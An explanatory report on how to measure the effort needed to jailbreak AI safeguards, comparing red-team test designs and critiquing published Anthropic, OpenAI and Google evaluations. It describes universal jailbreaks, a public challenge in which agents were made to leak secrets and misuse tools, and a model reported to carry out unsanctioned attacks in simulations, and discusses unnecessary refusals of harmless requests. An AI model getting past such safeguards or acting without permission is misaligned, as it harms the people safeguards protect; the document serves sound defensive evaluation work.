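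People who are partway through a project when the jailbreak appears keep their progress. For instance, at 26 hours per request, the potter has 12 answers after 43 days and needs another 64.5 days for the rest. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak on day 43, she finishes on day 49.

Clymer and colleagues' pseudo-code for this simulation seems to contain another error. It adds the chance of success reached before the jailbreak to a later figure that already includes it, which would overstate the risk. They also assume that a published jailbreak attracts no additional misusers, which could understate the risk. A month is far too slow if a project takes only days, but they leave that case for future work.

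### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute publishes the best-known measurements of how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. The UK government describes the difference between the first two systems in the table as a roughly 40-fold improvement, but the later figures are no higher.

| System | Type of misuse | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| First of two systems in the Institute's 2025 report | Biological | 10 minutes |
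| Second system, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| One model described in December 2025 | Biological | 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber | 6 hours |

The third and fourth rows come from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies (2025), a member of the Institute's staff. They show that one figure can't describe a whole model, because developers defend some subjects much more heavily than others. The news site The Decoder reported on the Institute's work on GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated the safeguards afterwards, but the Institute could not verify the final version.

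The security vendor Penligent cites OpenAI's account that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The Institute does not appear to have published a comparable time for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

Each of these times is a single observation, and the time to find a jailbreak depends partly on luck. If the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same every hour, one find after seven hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. Two observations are also too few to support a figure as precise as "40-fold" for the difference between the two systems. On the same assumption, the true difference could be almost nothing or more than a thousandfold. However, only the second system required a new attack, which suggests a real improvement.

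The figures also can't be used directly in the uplift model as a novice's hours, because the experts sometimes have help that no misuser would get. In its work with the Institute, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. A novice may also be slower. The potter's ten-day project would take about 10.9 days if she were as fast as an expert who needs seven hours, but 27.5 days if she were 20 times slower.

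Other people's work can also save a novice these hours. If someone posts the jailbreak online, E(r) falls to the time needed to find the post, and many misusers benefit at once. Attack software has a similar effect. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Recording only human hours would miss much of the effort behind such an attack, so organisers should also record spending on computing.

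### Counts of attempts

Many large tests record attempts instead of time. Gray Swan (2025), a security company, ran a month-long public challenge with the AI Security Institute. Participants tried to make 22 models break rules while acting as agents, for example by revealing secrets or misusing tools. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 1.47% for the most robust model to 6.49% for the least robust. Participants broke every model many times on all 44 target behaviours.

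These rates correspond to about 68 chats per success on the most robust model and 15 on the least robust. Converting them to hours requires knowing how long the chats took. If each chat took two minutes, a success would take about 2.3 hours on the most robust model and half an hour on the least robust. If people worked harder on the most robust model and spent ten minutes per chat there, a success would take more than 11 hours, but the published rates would be the same.

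A count also can't distinguish between participants who have broken everything. The top five participants each had 924 different successes, which suggests that this was the maximum. Gray Swan ranked them by speed instead. The prizes rewarded the number of successes, so participants had good reason to reuse a working method wherever they could. A method that works on 40 behaviours adds 40 successes to the count, although the participant only had to put in the effort to find it once.

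Developers still report shares of this kind. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If every try were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 12 tries to succeed once against Astra and 2.4 against GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who learns from each refusal could need fewer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a measure that is closer to an evasion cost curve. Automated attackers converse with the model and adapt to its replies, and OpenAI plots how often the model withstands every attack in a budget of n attempts. The plot shows how protection declines as attackers make more attempts, which a single success rate doesn't show. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in deployment. If OpenAI repeated the test on the full system and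 recorded the time and cost of each attempt, it could replace n with hours or dollars and use the curve to estimate E(r) for attackers with similar software.

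## Choosing a set-up and judging a published result

The three set-ups can give very different estimates of effort for the same safeguards, so the choice between them can decide whether a developer releases a model. Clymer and colleagues think any of the three can support a valid safety case if the developer implements it correctly. They rank the set-ups by realism and conservativeness but don't give their costs, so the expense row below is a rough judgement based on what each requires.

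| | Blind, with penalties | Blind, free submissions | Disclosed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| What red teamers know | The questions | The questions | The questions and the answers |
| Cost of a wrong submission | Heavy, to represent a set-back | A short wait | A short wait, which rarely matters |
| Feedback | As little as possible | A score or verdict each time | A score, and their own comparison with the answer |
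| Realism | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| Conservativeness | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Expense | High: new questions, uninformed red teamers and an estimate of each set-back | Moderate: new questions and uninformed red teamers | Moderate: reusable questions, but graders must check prompts for copying |
| Main failure | Too large a penalty makes weak safeguards look strong | Feedback makes adequate safeguards look weak | Success may show only that red teamers supplied or recognised the answer |

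Clymer and colleagues expect that less conservative tests will take more work, for example in threat modelling. A disclosed target may still take a lot of work if the answers are dangerous, because the organisers then have to vet everyone who receives the answers.

### The case for and against conservative tests

Suppose a developer wants potters to need at least ten hours per answer. The table compares three sets of safeguards that differ only in how long it takes to get one candidate answer from the model. A quarter of the candidates are right, or half if the red team knows the answer and can correct the model. In the test with penalties, each wrong answer costs eight hours. (All numbers in the examples in this section are invented.)

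| Safeguards | Time per candidate | Disclosed target | Blind, free submissions | Blind, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly useless | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 24.2 hours |
| Moderate | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 26 hours |
| Strong | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |

The strong safeguards meet the ten-hour standard in every test. The main argument for a conservative test is that if they pass with a disclosed target, the developer doesn't have to estimate set-backs or show that the red team didn't know the answers, because a misuser's ignorance could only add to the 12 hours.

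The moderate safeguards fail both conservative tests, although the potter would need 26 hours. A developer that ran only a conservative test would hold back a model that meets the developer's own standard.

However, the nearly useless safeguards also pass the realistic test. The protection against the potter comes almost entirely from the model's errors, and it would disappear if the next model were more accurate or she found a quick way to check answers. The developer can detect this by running the helpful-only model under the same rules. If people need almost as long with that model, the safeguards add very little.

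The realistic result also depends on the estimated set-back. If a wrong answer really sets the potter back two hours instead of eight, she needs only eight hours per answer against the moderate safeguards, and those safeguards should have failed the test. A conservative test can't go wrong this way because it doesn't use the estimate.

A failure is weaker evidence that a system's safeguards are inadequate when adequate safeguards often fail too. Suppose an institute tests 100 systems, 50 with adequate safeguards and 50 without. Its conservative test fails all 50 inadequate systems, but also 40 of the adequate ones. Its realistic test fails 40 of the inadequate systems and five of the adequate ones.

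| Result | Share of these systems that are adequate |
|---|---|
| Pass on the conservative test | 10 of 10, or 100% |
| Fail on the conservative test | 40 of 90, or 44% |
| Pass on the realistic test | 45 of 55, or 82% |
| Fail on the realistic test | 5 of 45, or 11% |

A system that fails the conservative test still has a 44% chance of being adequate, down from 50% before the test. This is the problem behind Clymer and colleagues' warning about "crying wolf". Staff who see most systems fail may stop treating a failure as a warning. Or the developer may tighten the safeguards until they pass, and ordinary users will then have more requests refused.

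Passing the realistic test is more informative than that failure, but it is not always enough to justify a release. For every inadequate system that passes, 4.5 adequate ones do. If releasing an inadequate system does more than 4.5 times as much harm as withholding an adequate one, the developer shouldn't release on this evidence alone. The ratio of harms might be close to one for a glaze recipe, but is presumably far higher for a biological weapon. Conservative tests therefore seem right for the most dangerous subjects, even though many adequate systems will fail them. For less serious misuse, the false alarms may do more harm than they prevent.

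Clymer and colleagues don't regard this trade-off as settled. They call for more work on evaluations that are reliable without being highly conservative.

### Which set-up to use in three cases

For a first test before release, the blind set-up with free submissions is a sensible choice, because the questions are new and the organisers can recruit people who don't know the answers. Suppose the red team needs two hours per answer and a test with penalties would give 26, as with the moderate safeguards above.

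If the developer requires one hour per answer, the safeguards have already passed. If it requires 40 hours, the safeguards would also fail the realistic test, so the developer should strengthen them instead of paying for another test. A second test, with penalties, is useful only if the requirement is between two and 26 hours. That test would need new questions or new people, because the first red team now knows some of the answers.

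**A continuous bounty that reuses its questions.** Returning participants already know some of the answers, so the bounty gradually becomes a test with a disclosed target. Penalties would be a poor choice, because prior knowledge distorts scoring with penalties the most. The organisers should score answers a participant already has under the rules for a disclosed target. This adds little new danger, because the participant already knows them.

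Only newcomers take the test blind, so only their hours can be used to estimate a novice's. Once there are too few newcomers for a useful estimate, the organisers need new questions. Until then, returning participants can still find new flaws.

**A test with public proxies.** If red teamers can look up a harmless answer, the developer should give it to all of them. Otherwise, the hours they take will depend on who happened to search for it. Sharing the answer doesn't raise the usual objection to disclosure, that it spreads dangerous information.

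Safeguards may block the proxy more firmly than the real question, and disclosure doesn't correct for this. A few trusted staff should therefore try the successful methods on the real question before the developer accepts a pass. If the red team needed 12 hours on the proxy but the staff need only 3 on the real question, the safeguards don't meet a 10-hour standard.

### Measuring the gap between two set-ups

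A developer could also run two set-ups side by side and compare the results. The organisers would recruit people who don't know the subject, pair those with similar records of evading safeguards, and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair faces penalties. Both groups would get the same questions and safeguards. The organisers would then measure the gap by dividing the typical hours in one group by those in the other.

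Red teamers differ greatly in speed, so small groups give poor estimates. Suppose everyone finishes, the measured gap between the groups is 13-fold, and individual times typically differ from their group's typical time by a factor of 2.7 in either direction. With 20 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 25. With five in each, it runs from about 3 to 56. Good pairing would narrow both intervals.

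The organisers might need fewer red teamers if each one worked under both set-ups, with half starting with penalties and half without. The organisers would have to use different questions in the two parts.

A developer that knows the gap can run the test with free submissions in later rounds and multiply the result by the gap, but only while conditions stay similar. If the next model's candidate answers are right half the time instead of a quarter of the time, the potter needs one hour with free submissions and nine with penalties. The gap is then nine, so multiplying by 13 would overstate the barrier. The gap will also differ between subjects, because wrong answers waste more time in some than in others.

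### Questions to put to a published result

The AI Security Institute has published a template of questions for developers who evaluate their own safeguards. Someone reading a published result can start with a shorter list:

- Which safeguards did the organisers test, and on which model?
- What did the red teamers know about the answers and the safeguards?
- What feedback did they get, and how often could they retry?
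- How much detail did an answer need, and how many answers counted as success?
- Who wrote the questions, and had the safeguard team seen them?
- How many hours did each person work, including those who found nothing?
- How many harmless requests does the same system refuse?

The table applies most of these questions to two tests by Anthropic and one by OpenAI.

| | Anthropic's first bounty (2025) | Final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) | OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
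|---|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype with very strict classifiers | Classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The model without its production safeguards |
| Attackers' knowledge | The questions and a description of the safeguards | The questions, plus earlier ones with rubrics | The attackers are AI models |
| Feedback | Which answers passed, with one retry for most of the programme | Not stated | In the adaptive test, the model's replies |
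| Standard | Half the baseline's detail on all ten questions | Half the baseline's detail on all eight questions | Whether a reply could meaningfully help with harm |
| Effort | Estimated 4,720 hours by 183 active participants | Estimated 1,736 hours, number of people not stated | Number of attempts |
| Refusals | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic | 0.05% of production traffic | 2.2% of harmless biology prompts |

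### Anthropic's tests

The hours and the refusal rate must come from the same system, because any safeguard can withstand a red team if it refuses enough. The system attacked in Sharma and colleagues' bounty refused 44% of traffic. They later built classifiers for the same subjects that refused about 1.74%. These did better on a sample of the red team's old prompts, but nobody in the bounty had tried to get past them, so Sharma and colleagues warn that the newer results may not be representative. The red team's hours therefore can't be paired with the lower refusal rate.

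The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is better evidence, because the 1,736 hours of red teaming and the 0.05% refusal rate apply to the same safeguards. Its classifiers also need only 3.5% as much computing as the older system's. However, the paper doesn't report the number of participants, so readers can't tell whether anyone worked long enough to develop a difficult attack. It also omits the number of successes on each question.

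A low overall refusal rate can hide frequent refusals for a small group of users. If one message in 1,000 were a legitimate question about sensitive biology, and all the refusals fell on those messages, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean the system refused half of them. Sharma and colleagues found that their later classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. A developer should therefore report the refusal rate for the scientists most likely to be affected as well as the overall rate.

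Readers also need to check the exact wording of a claim about universal jailbreaks. For the final system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that no attack got even half the baseline's detail on all eight questions. For the third of its four systems, it reports only that no attack got detail similar to an unprotected model's. That weaker claim would still be true if an attack had got half the baseline's detail on every question.

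Developers sometimes use a test of one system as evidence for another. In a report on its classifier safeguards, Anthropic cites both large-scale red teaming of earlier versions and tests of release candidates by its own teams and outside partners. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, according to its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its safety evaluations.

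*Constitutional Classifiers++* argues that the choice of protected model matters little, because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The argument is less convincing for the paper's final system, whose first check reads the protected model's internal activity. That check has to be adapted to each new model, so a result from one model may not carry over to another.

A test of classifiers also covers only part of the protection. The AI Security Institute distinguishes three kinds of safeguards: system safeguards limit what a user can get from the model, access safeguards keep misusers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. Anthropic lets some vetted users work without the classifiers' restrictions, and a red team that attacks only the classifiers doesn't test whether a misuser could pass the vetting or take over one of those accounts.

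Maintenance matters because the hours measured in a red team test no longer apply once someone publishes a working jailbreak. Anthropic's Risk Report treats highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks as a separate threat and has a section on their availability and remediation.

### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI bases this claim on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing, but the overview doesn't give the hours, the pass mark or the rules of any test. The longer system card has more detail.

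In one of the card's tests, OpenAI measured how often Astra refused a fixed set of hostile prompts that other AI models had written to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this put the older models at a disadvantage, so some of Astra's apparent improvement may come from the choice of prompts. The same could be true of the rise in refusals of cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI reported elsewhere. Half of the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. This helps to show that Astra didn't just learn to recognise familiar attacks, but it doesn't make the comparison with older models fair.

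These tests left out the production safeguards, so the results should understate the barrier a user faces, but they don't show by how much.

The card is more useful for judging how much the safeguards hinder users, because it reports refusals of harmless biology prompts separately. These figures again cover only the model's own replies, without the monitoring around it.

| Biology prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
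|---|---|---|
| Severe: unsafe replies | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Dual-use: unsafe replies | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Harmless: unnecessary refusals | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Unsafe replies to severe prompts became much rarer, while unnecessary refusals doubled. That may be a good trade-off for a subject this dangerous. OpenAI's 2.2% isn't comparable to Anthropic's 0.05%, because it covers only biology prompts, while Anthropic's figure covers all traffic.

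OpenAI's main concern for its current biological safeguards is a novice who pursues a known pathogen and would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. This supports measuring how many answers a person can get instead of counting single failures. OpenAI tests its safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of misuser.

It has shared those scenarios with selected outside parties but not the public, and it keeps its full Safeguards Report internal because parts of the report could help attackers. Readers therefore can't check whether the scenarios represent real projects. The AI Security Institute suggests that developers share their justification with outside reviewers and publish a redacted version, which could include the pass mark and the hours without describing any attack.

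The announcement of OpenAI's permanent biology bounty gives even less detail. It leaves out the feedback rules, the pass mark and the hours participants have worked, so an unclaimed prize could mean that hardly anyone tried.

### Google's reports and government tests

Google DeepMind publishes its full evaluation results and mitigation plans in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards, so the reports are a better starting point. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies a framework that covers weapons-related information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. A list of subjects shows which harms a developer has considered, but readers need to know a test's rules and hours to judge the safeguards against any of them.

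Government institutes often test safeguards before release, but the public may learn only that a test took place. *Constitutional Classifiers++* thanks the AI Security Institute, its US counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and FAR.AI for red teaming versions of Anthropic's system. It doesn't report what they found or which versions they tested, so the acknowledgement is not evidence that the final system withstood a government test.

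Some government tests of the same models don't measure how long a user needs to get past the safeguards. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, but that result concerns what the model does without permission. In July 2025 OpenAI worked with CAISI to find security vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT agent. Fixing them makes a product more secure, but it doesn't show how long a novice would need to extract a dangerous answer from the model.
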